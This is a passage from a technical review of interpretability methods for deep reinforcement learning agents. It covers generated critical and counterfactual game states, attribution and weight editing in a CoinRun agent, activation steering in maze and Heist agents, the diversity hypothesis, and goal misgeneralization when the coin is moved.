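They attribute this to how little visual skill CoinRun requires. An agent can recognize a coin from a small configuration of pixels that appears nowhere else in the game. This shortcut works on the narrow range of images the game draws, but gradient ascent searches all possible images, and the shortcut responds unpredictably to images outside that range.

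This explanation fits the evidence, including the poor results on Atari, but the researchers did not test it directly. If shortcuts were the problem, we might expect varied object graphics to force the agent to learn more general detectors, but the images did not improve. The researchers reply that an agent can solve even the altered game with shortcuts, which may be true but makes the explanation hard to refute.

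### Generating critical states

Rupprecht and colleagues avoided the problem with a learned prior, a variational autoencoder trained on 10,000 frames of the agent's own play. Its encoder network compresses a screen into a short description of 100 numbers, and its decoder network redraws the screen from that description. The trained decoder can also draw new screens from descriptions that match no recorded frame.

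An ordinary autoencoder tends to leave out small objects. If the ball in Pong covers 4 of 7,056 pixels, omitting it adds at most 4/7,056, or about 0.0006, to the average squared error, so training does little to correct the omission. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore weighted each pixel's error by its share of a gradient heatmap of the agent. If the ball has 30% of the heatmap's total, omitting it can add as much as 0.3 to the error, about 500 times more. They knew that such heatmaps had been questioned as explanations, and used them only to direct the training. A second term in the loss penalizes any difference between the agent's outputs on the original screen and on the redrawn one. A third keeps the descriptions close to a standard bell curve, so that random points give usable screens.

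They tested the result by letting the agent play while seeing only redrawn screens. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

| Game | Ordinary autoencoder | Heatmap weighting only | Full method | Real screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Atlantis | 95 | 98 | 109 | 108 |
| Q*bert | 26 | 28 | 31 | 64 |

In Pong and Atlantis, the redrawn screens contain what the agent needs to play. In Q*bert, the agent loses about half its score when it plays from redrawn screens, so images from the Q*bert generator are less trustworthy.

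The second stage searches the 100-dimensional space for a point whose screen meets some target, with a penalty for straying into regions where the decoder had little training. The targets use smooth versions of the maximum and minimum Q-value:

$$M(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}} \qquad\qquad m(q) = -M(-q)$$

For Q-values of 1, 2 and 5 with $\beta = 1$, $M$ is about 4.8 and $m$ about 1.3. Making $M$ small gives a screen where even the best action has poor prospects, making $m$ large gives one where every action is good, and making $M - m$ large gives a critical state, where the right choice matters a lot. The search minimizes these targets, but the paper prints the last two with the wrong sign. Users can also maximize the value of a single action.

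In one critical state from Kung Fu Master, enemies approached from both sides while the player was low on health. In one from Name This Game, the player was next to the pipe that refills its air. Such scenes are plausible but reveal no weaknesses. Rupprecht and colleagues did report three weaknesses, one in an Atari game and two in a driving simulator they had built.

In Seaquest, many of the images generated to maximize an action's Q-value showed a nearly empty oxygen meter, whichever action was chosen, although the only sensible action in that situation is to go up. This suggested that the agent had not learned to resurface. When it played several games, most of its deaths were indeed from suffocation.

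The driving agent learned to go fast while avoiding pedestrians. Images that maximized the value of braking mostly contained cars and people, but one showed an empty road, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent brakes needlessly. They report no driving test of this, but they did test the third weakness. They trained another agent among pedestrians who crossed carefully, then generated screens with a low expected return. These showed red lights and other cars but never an imminent collision with a person. In a second version of the simulator, where people crossed while looking at their phones, the agent ran them over.

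Both checks confirmed the predicted behaviour, but it's less clear how much the generated images contributed. If an agent often suffocates, many of the training frames show low oxygen, so the generator may draw such screens whatever the target is. Rupprecht and colleagues concede that someone could have found the flaw by going through the 10,000 frames, but argue that reviewing a handful of samples is quicker. Similarly, a generator trained where pedestrians are careful has few near-collisions in its training frames, and would rarely draw one even if the agent gave them a low value.

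### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual state is a screen changed just enough to alter the agent's action. It gives a more specific explanation than a critical state does, such as why the agent fired on a given screen instead of moving left. Olson, Khanna and colleagues first presented a method for generating these states in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) and developed it further in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021).

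The method aims to separate what determines the agent's action from everything else on the screen. An encoder compresses each frame to 16 numbers. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from those numbers, while the encoder learns to prevent this. A generator then redraws the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. Since the 16 numbers should no longer contain the information behind the action, the generator has to get it from the probabilities. Changing the probabilities should therefore change only the parts of the picture relevant to the action.

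Simply setting the desired action's probability to 1 gives poor images, because the agent rarely produces such an output. Olson and colleagues instead trained another autoencoder on the agent's last hidden layer and searched its compressed space. Starting from the point $z_0$ for the original screen, the search looks for a point $z$ that minimizes

$$\lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(a' \mid z)\big)$$

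where $\pi(a' \mid z)$ is the probability of the desired action $a'$. The first term keeps the change small and the second makes the new action more likely. The generator draws the final image from the probabilities at that point.

In one Q*bert example, the agent would have jumped up and to the left if the square on its upper right had already been yellow. In Crazy Climber, it would have climbed if the enemy above it had been gone. One Seaquest image was clearly wrong because it showed two submarines, and the training data never contained more than one. Small objects such as shots sometimes vanished from the generated images.

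Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate how real Space Invaders images looked, from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, counterfactual images 4.00, and images from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. In a separate study, the counterfactual images helped people identify an agent that could not see its own ship.

They did not measure how often the agent takes the intended action when it sees the generated image. They argued that the action's probability is a misleading score because it can be high for an obviously fake image or for one with changes too small to see. But an image that doesn't change the action is not a counterfactual, however realistic it looks, and their training doesn't require the generated image to change the action.

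Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, addressed this with a simpler design. They sorted screens by the agent's chosen action and adapted StarGAN, an existing model for translating images between categories, such as photographs of horses into zebras. The generator takes a screen and a target action. The discriminator classifies the result as real or generated and predicts which action it belongs to. The generator must also turn the new screen back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

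They also prepared the training data more carefully, dropping screens on which the agent had moved at random, removing duplicates, and balancing the number of screens per action. Without these steps, the success rate for one Pac-Man agent fell from 59% to 45%.

In the table, validity is the share of generated images on which the agent chose the intended action. The three Pac-Man agents earned rewards for different things during training.

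| Agent | Validity, Olson → Huber | Pixel values left unchanged, Olson → Huber |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, usual score | 28% → 59% | 33% → 73% |
| Pac-Man, power pills only | 20% → 49% | 32% → 70% |
| Pac-Man, survival | 20% → 46% | 32% → 45% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% → 70% | 89% → 97% |
| Space Invaders, cannot see its ship | 17% → 53% | 94% → 96% |

Huber and colleagues' method is clearly better, but between 30% and 54% of its images still fail to produce the intended action. One reason may be that the agent takes no part in the generator's training. A discriminator learns to imitate the agent's choices instead, and it can link an image to the intended action even when the agent would choose a different one. The generator also produces only one frame while the agent needs four, so the researchers test the agent on four copies of the same frame. The lack of motion alone could change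 the agent's action.

Saulières compares the two methods on a Ms. Pac-Man screen where the agent moves right and the desired action is left. Ms. Pac-Man has disappeared from Olson and colleagues' image, while in the other method's image she is partly visible on the left side of the maze.

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) creates counterfactuals by removing objects from a frame instead of generating a whole screen. In one Seaquest example, removing a shark changes the agent's action from diving and firing to moving down and right. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) still uses a generator, but runs a model of the environment in reverse to produce an earlier state from which the agent would have done what the user wanted. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied counterfactual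 methods for reinforcement learning agents only in simple settings like grid worlds and Atari games.

### The agent or the generator?

An image from plain activation maximization depends only on the agent and the penalties, but is usually unreadable. A generator makes the image readable by supplying most of its content, so it is hard to tell which parts come from the agent. Rupprecht and colleagues note that their method produces reasonable images even for Montezuma's Revenge, where their DQN had learned no meaningful policy. They count this as a strength, but it also means that a reasonable image is not evidence that the agent has learned a meaningful policy. A useful control would be to run the same search on an untrained network and see whether people can tell the two sets of images apart.

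Counterfactual images have a related problem. In Olson and colleagues' method, the size of the difference between the two pictures depends partly on a setting the researchers choose, which controls how strictly the encoder must hide the action. A low value gives nearly invisible changes and a high one gives distorted screens. They doubled their usual value for the flawed agent so that the changes would be easy to see. The method aims to change the image just enough to alter the action, but it may change the image more than that or, as the validity figures show, not enough.

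The game may also never be able to reach the state shown in a generated image. Rupprecht and colleagues showed that 73% of their driving images differ from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of the pixels, but a new image does not necessarily show a possible state. A generated screen has no corresponding emulator state, so researchers cannot resume the game from it to check whether the agent's low estimate of future reward was justified or where its new action would lead.

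A generated image can establish fairly little. If the agent chooses a different action on the generated image than on the original screen, that shows how the network responds, and the difference between the two screens suggests a cause. An experimenter can then test this by creating the same difference in the game itself, as Rupprecht and colleagues did when they sent distracted pedestrians across the road.

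## Features of a CoinRun agent, found by attribution and tested by editing weights

An experimenter can test an explanation of an agent by changing the game or by changing the network. If certain units detect buzzsaws, disconnecting them should make the agent run into buzzsaws without otherwise changing its play. In 2020, researchers tried this on their CoinRun agent, from which they had previously got only clouds of colour. To find the units, they traced the agent's value estimate back to a hidden layer.

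### A simplified network

The agent has no memory, so its choice of action depends only on the current frame. Because the coin is the only reward, the critic's output is close to the probability that the agent will complete the level, discounted slightly for each remaining step. With a discount factor of 0.999, certain success 100 steps away has a value of about 90%.

The researchers simplified the IMPALA network, hoping to make it easier to interpret without lowering the score. They used five convolutional layers instead of 12, followed by added dense layers. They removed the residual connections, which let activations skip layers, so all information has to pass through every layer. They also changed the pooling layers, which shrink the grid of activations, to make the gradients smoother. Reducing the number of layers seemed to matter most. The object detectors were then concentrated in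 the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels, instead of being spread over several layers among units that are hard to interpret.

### Dividing the value estimate among hidden activations

Let $A(x)$ be the third layer's activations for a frame $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network up to the value output, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The simplest way to attribute the value to the activations is to multiply each activation by the gradient of $F$ with respect to it. This has the same weakness as a gradient heatmap, because an activation that helped produce the value gets zero attribution if increasing it further would no longer change the value.

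Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient over a path instead. It starts with all activations at zero and scales them up together until they reach their actual values:

$$\text{attribution} = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla_a F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

The parts add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, the value estimate minus the output when the layer's activations are all zero. The researchers approximated the integral with ten steps, $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$.

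In an invented example, a layer has a coin channel with an activation of 2 and a buzzsaw channel with an activation of 1. The value estimate is 0.5, plus 0.4 times the coin activation (capped at 1), minus 0.1 times the buzzsaw activation, which gives 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.8.

| Channel | Activation | Gradient at the end of the path | Gradient × activation | Average gradient along the path | Integrated gradients |
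|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Buzzsaw | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | | | −0.1 | | 0.3 |

The coin channel stops affecting the value halfway along the path, so its average gradient is 0.2, half of 0.4. The integrated gradients add up to 0.3, which is 0.8 − 0.5. The simpler method assigns the coin zero attribution, although the coin is the main reason the value is high.

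As with LRP, the credits add up to the correct total, but other ways of dividing it could also be reasonable. If the value rose with the product of the two activations, integrated gradients would give each channel half the credit, whatever their sizes. The result also depends on starting from zero, a choice the researchers defend on the grounds that $F(0)$ is about as large as the average value estimate.

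For a real frame, the method gives one number for each channel at each position. The researchers call positive numbers "good news", because they raise the critic's estimate of success, and negative numbers "bad news".

### From 32 channels to a few features

Thirty-two maps per frame are too many to read, so the researchers reduced them with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). They sampled a few thousand frames of play and built a table with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. NMF approximates this table $X$ by a product of two smaller ones,

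$$X \approx WH$$

with no negative numbers in either. Each row of $H$ is a direction, a list of 32 weights that defines one feature. The matching column of $W$ gives the strength of that feature at each position.

Researchers usually apply NMF to activations, which works because a convolutional layer's outputs are never negative. Attributions can be negative, so the CoinRun researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. A position with attributions (0.4, −0.1) becomes the rows (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.1). A single feature can then include a channel whose attribution is positive in one place and negative in another.

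Attributions are useful here because a channel can respond strongly to something that hardly affects the value estimate. NMF with 16 features on activations picked out many walls, platform ends and screen edges, as well as coins and buzzsaws. NMF with only four features on attributions picked out buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixed feature for the agent or an enemy moving right. Each direction nearly matched a single channel, so the method mostly selected the channels that mattered.

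The researchers labeled the features by hand, based on dataset examples, which are the patches of real frames where a feature is strongest. Some labels were uncertain, such as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

A feature can also respond to unrelated things in different parts of the screen, so the researchers made a second display that shows the strongest example at each position. For the coin feature, it showed coins on the right and white squares in the top left corner, where CoinRun paints the agent's horizontal velocity. The feature responds both to coins and to running right at full speed. Someone who saw only the strongest patches overall might have thought it responded only to coins.

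### Failures and hallucinations

The researchers coloured the features, laid them over videos of play and looked for the causes of the agent's mistakes. The agent failed about one level in 200. (A test on 10,000 levels gave a slightly higher rate of 0.73%.) They describe three failures in detail:

- In mid-air, the agent moved too far to the right because an enemy was passing in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The buzzsaw reappeared too late to avoid.
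- The agent pressed "down" to delay a jump. This made it step off a box and onto an enemy.
- The platform on which the agent meant to land moved below the bottom of the screen, and the agent did not steer far enough to reach it.

The hidden buzzsaw and the lost platform have the same cause, because an agent without memory can't react to something it saw a moment ago. The researchers add that an unlucky random draw from the policy often plays a part. They chose the three cases by hand, so these do not show how common each cause is.

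To find errors that did not end in failure, they searched for steps where the outcome differed most from the critic's prediction. Some were what they call hallucinations, in which the network responded to an object that wasn't there. In one, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. Attribution traced this to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall, where coins often are. In another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for one step because the agent's own character, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, set off the buzzsaw feature. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's play.

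These explanations are more specific than most readings of heatmaps, because they include the channel that responded as well as the place on the screen. But each is inferred from a single frame. Erasing the yellow-brown shape and checking whether the value estimate stays at 95% would directly test the explanation of the first error.

### Making the agent blind to one hazard

The researchers did run a direct test of the features themselves. They changed the weights so that later layers could no longer receive a particular feature. If $v$ is the feature's direction, the matrix

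$$P = I - \frac{vv^T}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes the part of any activation vector that lies along $v$ and keeps the rest. With two channels and $v = (3, 4)$, for instance, $P$ turns the activations (3, 4) into (0, 0), while (4, −3), which is at right angles to $v$, stays as it is. The researchers multiplied the next convolutional layer's weights by $P$, which has the same effect as applying $P$ to the activations at every position before that layer reads them. Since each direction nearly matched one channel, the edit amounted to setting that channel's outgoing weights to almost zero.

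They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure. They also ran the original network on levels with invisible buzzsaws, to show how an agent that couldn't see them would do.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited: buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
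| Edited: left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made failures on buzzsaws about 34 times as common and did not increase any other kind of failure. Removing the enemy feature made failures on left-moving enemies about 29 times as common, but failures on right-moving enemies also rose, from 12 levels to 97. Enemies can turn around, so the agent may have failed to notice some enemies while they moved left and collided with them after they turned right.

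The researchers used the label to predict which hazard would kill the edited agent, then tested the prediction by counting collisions over thousands of levels. This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap, because the prediction could easily have failed. If the label had been wrong, the agent would have failed on some other hazard or not changed, and a clumsy edit would have made it worse at everything. The researchers found the features through the critic's value estimate, but collisions depend on the agent's actions, so the actor must use the same channels.

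The edit made the agent only partly blind to buzzsaws. Its failure rate of 12.76% is about 39% of the way from the original agent's rate to the rate with invisible buzzsaws. The researchers briefly tried repeating the procedure, but reached at most about 50% blindness before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must therefore detect buzzsaws in other ways too. Because it has no connections that skip a layer, the remaining information must pass through the third layer along directions other than the one they removed. The label "buzzsaw" was right, but a frame in which this feature is inactive may still contain a buzzsaw that the agent avoids.

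The researchers edited only hazard features. The same test would reveal little about the coin feature, because an agent that couldn't see the coin could still reach it by running right. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) found signs that their CoinRun agent did not represent the coin at all, so some CoinRun agents may not learn a coin detector.

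*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five kinds of CoinRun agent using heatmaps and images reconstructed by an autoencoder. Each agent played only 10 levels, so the heatmaps may reflect memorized scenery more than general object detectors.

### Unexpected signs and a remainder

The CoinRun researchers report reasons to read their attributions cautiously. The attributions were very concentrated, with ten combinations of position and channel making up more than 80% of the total (ignoring signs) in one frame. The researchers also smoothed the displayed maps so that the size of a coloured area would match its importance, which makes the maps easier to read but less precise about position.

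Attribution sometimes had an unexpected sign. It was usually negative for buzzsaws, but in one frame the buzzsaw feature was positive at one position and negative at the next. The researchers' best guess is that the network divides value oddly between things that occur together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate in ordinary levels, but with the second solution a heatmap would mark the wall as negative, although the wall is no danger to the agent.

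Attributions were strangest in unusual frames, which are often the ones a researcher most wants to understand. In the frame with the imagined buzzsaw, most features had both large positive and large negative attribution, for which the researchers have no good explanation. A considerable part of the attribution also lay outside all the features. NMF weights all frames equally, so a few unusual frames have little influence on the directions it finds. The researchers displayed the remaining attribution as a "residual" feature, which shows how much the named features leave out.

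*Understanding RL Vision* found interpretable features in only one of the agent's five convolutional layers, and only when the agent had trained on many levels.

### Steering a maze agent through its activations

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, edited a different Procgen agent's activations as it ran, rather than its weights. In this game, a mouse moves through a random maze to reach a piece of cheese. Another group had trained the network, which has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, on mazes where the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. This is called goal misgeneralization, where an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

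The team first asked whether the choice was predictable. They collected 5,239 mazes containing a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. Three distances predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese":

- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese
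- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner

The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even when the number of steps was the same. For an agent that had simply learned to collect discounted reward, only the number of steps would matter.

Next, the researchers looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations. When they moved the cheese, a bright spot in 11 of the channels moved with it. To test whether these channels carry only the cheese's position, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry nothing else, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

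| What the researchers measured | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely action at the decision square changes (200 mazes) | 11% of cases | 40% of cases |
| Average change in action probabilities, 11 cheese channels (30 mazes) | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Average change in action probabilities, 11 random channels (30 mazes) | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The first row supports the idea, although the 11% figure means that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's position. The averages are weaker evidence. The cheese's position matters for the 11 channels and not for random ones, but swapping the cheese channels has a larger effect than swapping random channels even when the cheese hasn't moved. The researchers suspect they picked channels that strongly influence the action in general.

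They then set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5 at a place they chose. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they took the shortest path to each square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities the policy gave to the moves along it. For three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, this is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. Averaged over all squares in 13 × 13 mazes, this mean was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Their control was partial, since 0.647 per step gives about a 1% chance of following a ten-step path without a wrong move. Squares far from the route to the top right were the hardest to reach. Placing real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit, so, as with the buzzsaws, the network must have other ways of detecting the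 cheese.

### Subtracting the cheese

The team's other intervention subtracts a "cheese vector" from the network's activations, which requires no search for channels. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), a blog post that preceded the paper, illustrates it with a layer of two activations. If the activations at the start of a maze are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector is the difference, (1, 1). The researchers subtract this vector at every later step, so where the activations would be (2, 5), the rest of the network receives (1, 4). In the real network the vector has 32,768 entries.

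The researchers computed the vector only once, with the mouse at the starting square. Subtracting it there gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese, so its effect is trivial at that square but not at the others. Over 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding it had no effect. Adding random numbers of similar size made the policy incoherent, so disturbing the network in general does not explain the result.

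A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese lay within about two squares of the same position. This suggests that subtracting the vector hides cheese at one location. It would also explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the network already detects the cheese. In a few mazes, however, the edited network behaved differently from the original network in the same maze without cheese, so this description is only approximate.

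Mini and colleagues made a second vector by comparing a maze with a copy in which an open path reached further into the top right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the mouse away. When they added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both effects appeared.

The experiments do not show whether channel 55 contains the agent's goal or only its information about where the cheese is. A mouse with a fixed attraction to cheese and false information about its location would behave the same way as one whose goal had changed. The researchers had called the channels a "motivational API", a set of controls for the agent's goals. When a reader of the blog post questioned this description, one of the researchers replied that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is counts as redirecting its motivation. The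 evidence that the cheese vector hides the cheese fits the information reading slightly better.

The method also suits the maze game unusually well because the maze doesn't scroll, so the cheese stays at one position on the screen. In CoinRun the view moves with the agent, and a buzzsaw crosses the screen as the agent approaches. A vector computed for one position might not hide the buzzsaw at the next, whereas the weight edit removes a feature at every position. Turner acknowledged this in the post, and for a time thought it less likely that such vectors would work as well as the buzzsaw edit.

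A later paper, *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze Solving Policy* (2023), looked for where in the same network the wrong goal takes over. It found that many channels in the last convolutional layer represent a direction to move, such as up or left. These directions lead to the cheese when it is in its training area, but often point to the top right when it is elsewhere. Earlier channels may therefore track the cheese correctly without later layers using that information. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also found features for walls and pathways in a maze network, along with a bias towards the top right corner.

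### An agent with several goals

A later project used Heist, another Procgen game, to study how a network switches between targets. In Heist, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, each opening a lock, before it can reach a gem. The researchers trained a five-layer network modelled on the simplified CoinRun design for about 800 million steps, on an unlimited supply of levels.

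The researchers expected each key to have its own channels, like the cheese channels in the maze agent. To look for them, they let the agent walk through a T-shaped maze and, at every step, recorded the activations for four versions of the frame, each with a different object at the end of the corridor. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different average levels. As the agent walked, the levels for the four objects rose and fell almost in parallel, with average correlations of 0.96 in the fourth convolutional layer and 0.93 in the fifth.

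If the level of activity determines the target, adding one constant to a whole layer should change the target. The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any object.

| Layer | Constant added | Object the agent collected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key in 93% of trials |
| Fifth convolutional | +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
| Fifth convolutional | −5.8 | Red key in 52% |
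| Second convolutional | +0.30 | Red key in 75% |
| Second convolutional | +0.40 | Gem in 12% |

The agent still found its way through the maze in most trials. But the theory gives no way to predict that adding +0.30 leads to the red key in one layer while −5.8 does in another, and the researchers admit that it is hard to know in advance where a given constant will lead. Adding a constant to every unit is also a crude change that would never occur in play.

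Their evidence for a mechanism is better. In some channels of the fifth layer, strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode as the agent collected the objects. When the researchers set the activations to zero over three arms of the cross, the agent went to the remaining arm every time, although the others were open. It did so even after they shuffled the objects, so the edit affects locations rather than particular keys. Setting 13 of the 32 channels to zero was enough. Zero is within these channels' normal range, so this test is more convincing than the ones that added constants.

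The researchers also claim that the convolutional layers identify the target and the dense layers work out the direction. Their evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a quantity from a layer's activations. The probes predicted the current target with 97% to 99% accuracy from the second convolutional layer onwards, but this fell to 77% in the second dense layer. Accuracy for the direction of movement was 64% in the fourth convolutional layer and 67% in the second dense layer. The target information fades, but a three-point gain in direction accuracy is little support for a separate stage that works out the direction. Probes also show only that the information is present, and the network may not use it.

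To check whether the shared channels hid separate detectors, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features, of which only a few are active at a time, and often separates meanings that a single unit mixes together. The new features behaved like the old channels, and changing one could send the agent to different objects depending on the value. Most of these changes required values higher than 99.9% of those seen in normal play, so they are better evidence about the network's weights than about its ordinary behaviour. The researchers caution that they studied one game and that most results come from a single saved copy of the agent.

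*Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to a DQN trained on a simple task. Some of the features are interpretable, but many never activate. Tools developed for language models may need changes to suit agents like this one.

Memory, which the CoinRun and maze agents lack, can also be edited. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) identified small circuits that store information in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment. Using gradients to edit the agent through these circuits changed its behaviour as intended in 90% of cases on average.

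## How varied training levels affect what can be interpreted

The CoinRun agent's detectors for coins, buzzsaws and enemies were in the third of its five convolutional layers, and the researchers found them only when the agent had trained on many levels. The researchers explain both findings with the diversity hypothesis. It holds that a network will usually develop features people can interpret at some level of abstraction if its training data vary enough at that level, and only if they do.

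CoinRun illustrates what a level of abstraction is. Its level generator randomizes the positions of objects, but it draws them with a handful of graphics and never changes the rules. The third layer of the agent's network locates objects, and their positions are what the generator varies. Earlier layers seem mostly to contain memorized arrangements of coloured pixels, and later layers respond to mixtures of objects that the researchers couldn't interpret.

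This pattern suggested the hypothesis, so it can't also be used to test it. Network design matters too, since in the same game the detectors weren't concentrated in one layer until the researchers reduced the number of layers.

### The argument for each direction

The "only if" half rests on the idea that a feature is easy to interpret only if it is general. For example, a unit that responds to buzzsaws wherever they appear is simple to describe. Training repeatedly on the same few levels does not favor such a unit, because recognizing the scenery of those levels works just as well.

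The researchers are less sure of the "if" half, that varied training levels are enough to produce interpretable features, and say it is not strictly true. A feature must also matter for the task. If the clouds in the background changed on every level, the agent would still not need a cloud detector. They expect the "if" half to hold very often in practice, because they think networks usually fail to generalize for lack of diversity.

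### Training on 100 to 100,000 levels

To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two runs for each number. The attribution interface produced eight features per agent. Two researchers, who were not shown the number of levels, independently scored the features on whether they focused consistently on the same objects and whether their effect on the value estimate made sense. (One feature in eight is 12.5%, so a score such as 8.75% means that the raters gave partial credit.)

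| Training levels | New levels completed, average of two runs | Features judged interpretable, average of four ratings | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4%, 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6%, 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54%, 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75%, 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70%, 96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so the differences between them don't come from how well they learned those levels. Performance on new levels and the share of interpretable features both generally rise with the number of training levels, but not at the same pace. An agent trained on 3,000 levels already solves 90% of new ones, while the raters could interpret only about a third of its features.

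The two raters' scores for the same agent differed by 17 percentage points on average. The largest gap was for one of the agents trained on 100 levels, which one rater scored at 52.5% and the other at 8.75%. That single high score also accounts for the apparent dip after 100 levels, since the other three ratings at 100 levels average 9%.

The researchers acknowledge that the raters could partly guess how many levels an agent had seen, because an agent that has memorized its levels produces a smoother graph of value estimates. They also found the rating tedious and stopped once the trend seemed clear, which introduces some selection bias. They call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

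Another problem with the scoring is that it partly measures whether the agent generalizes, so some of the link between generalization and interpretability is built into the score. One of the agents trained on 100 levels had a value estimate that rose steadily through each level, and its features picked out background objects. The researchers inferred that it had memorized how many steps were left. That is a fairly simple description of what the agent does, but its features would score badly because background objects are not supposed to affect the value.

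The experiment also changed the number of levels but not the generator. Ten thousand levels from one generator are a larger sample than a hundred, but they vary in the same ways. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) examines sample size and diversity separately, using synthetic data outside reinforcement learning. Raising a measure of diversity from 0.1 to 0.6 increased an algorithm's accuracy in selecting the correct features from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%, and larger samples helped less once diversity was high. Selecting the correct features is not the same as having interpretable ones, but the result is a reason not to treat the number of levels as a measure of diversity.

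### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels, as many as in the bottom row of the table. In these levels the coin was beside the wall at the far right, where CoinRun's generator normally puts it. The researchers then tested the agents on levels where the coin was somewhere else within reach. The agents still dodged hazards competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

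The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels made the failure much rarer (about a third as common, by one reader's estimate from an early version of the graph), and higher percentages reduced it further.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it by chance. Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin in training missed the coin somewhat less often when it was visible than when it was invisible, so it had some influence on them.

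The team also ran the test on the CoinRun researchers' published agent, which has a feature labelled "coin" with positive attribution, and it ignored the moved coin too. The feature does respond to coins, and attribution correctly showed that it raised the value estimate on ordinary levels, but neither fact meant that the agent would seek out coins.

### What the attribution showed

When the team applied the attribution interface to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer had positive attribution. No feature responded to coins alone, but some combined coins with buzzsaws and others combined coins with coloured ground. The team thought the model was sensitive to the coin in some way but could not say how, and considered the result inconclusive.

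One of the researchers behind the original interface replied with several reasons for caution:

- There are two versions of CoinRun. The published agent had trained on the one with velocity squares in the corner, and the moved-coin levels came from the one without them, so the test changed more than the coin.
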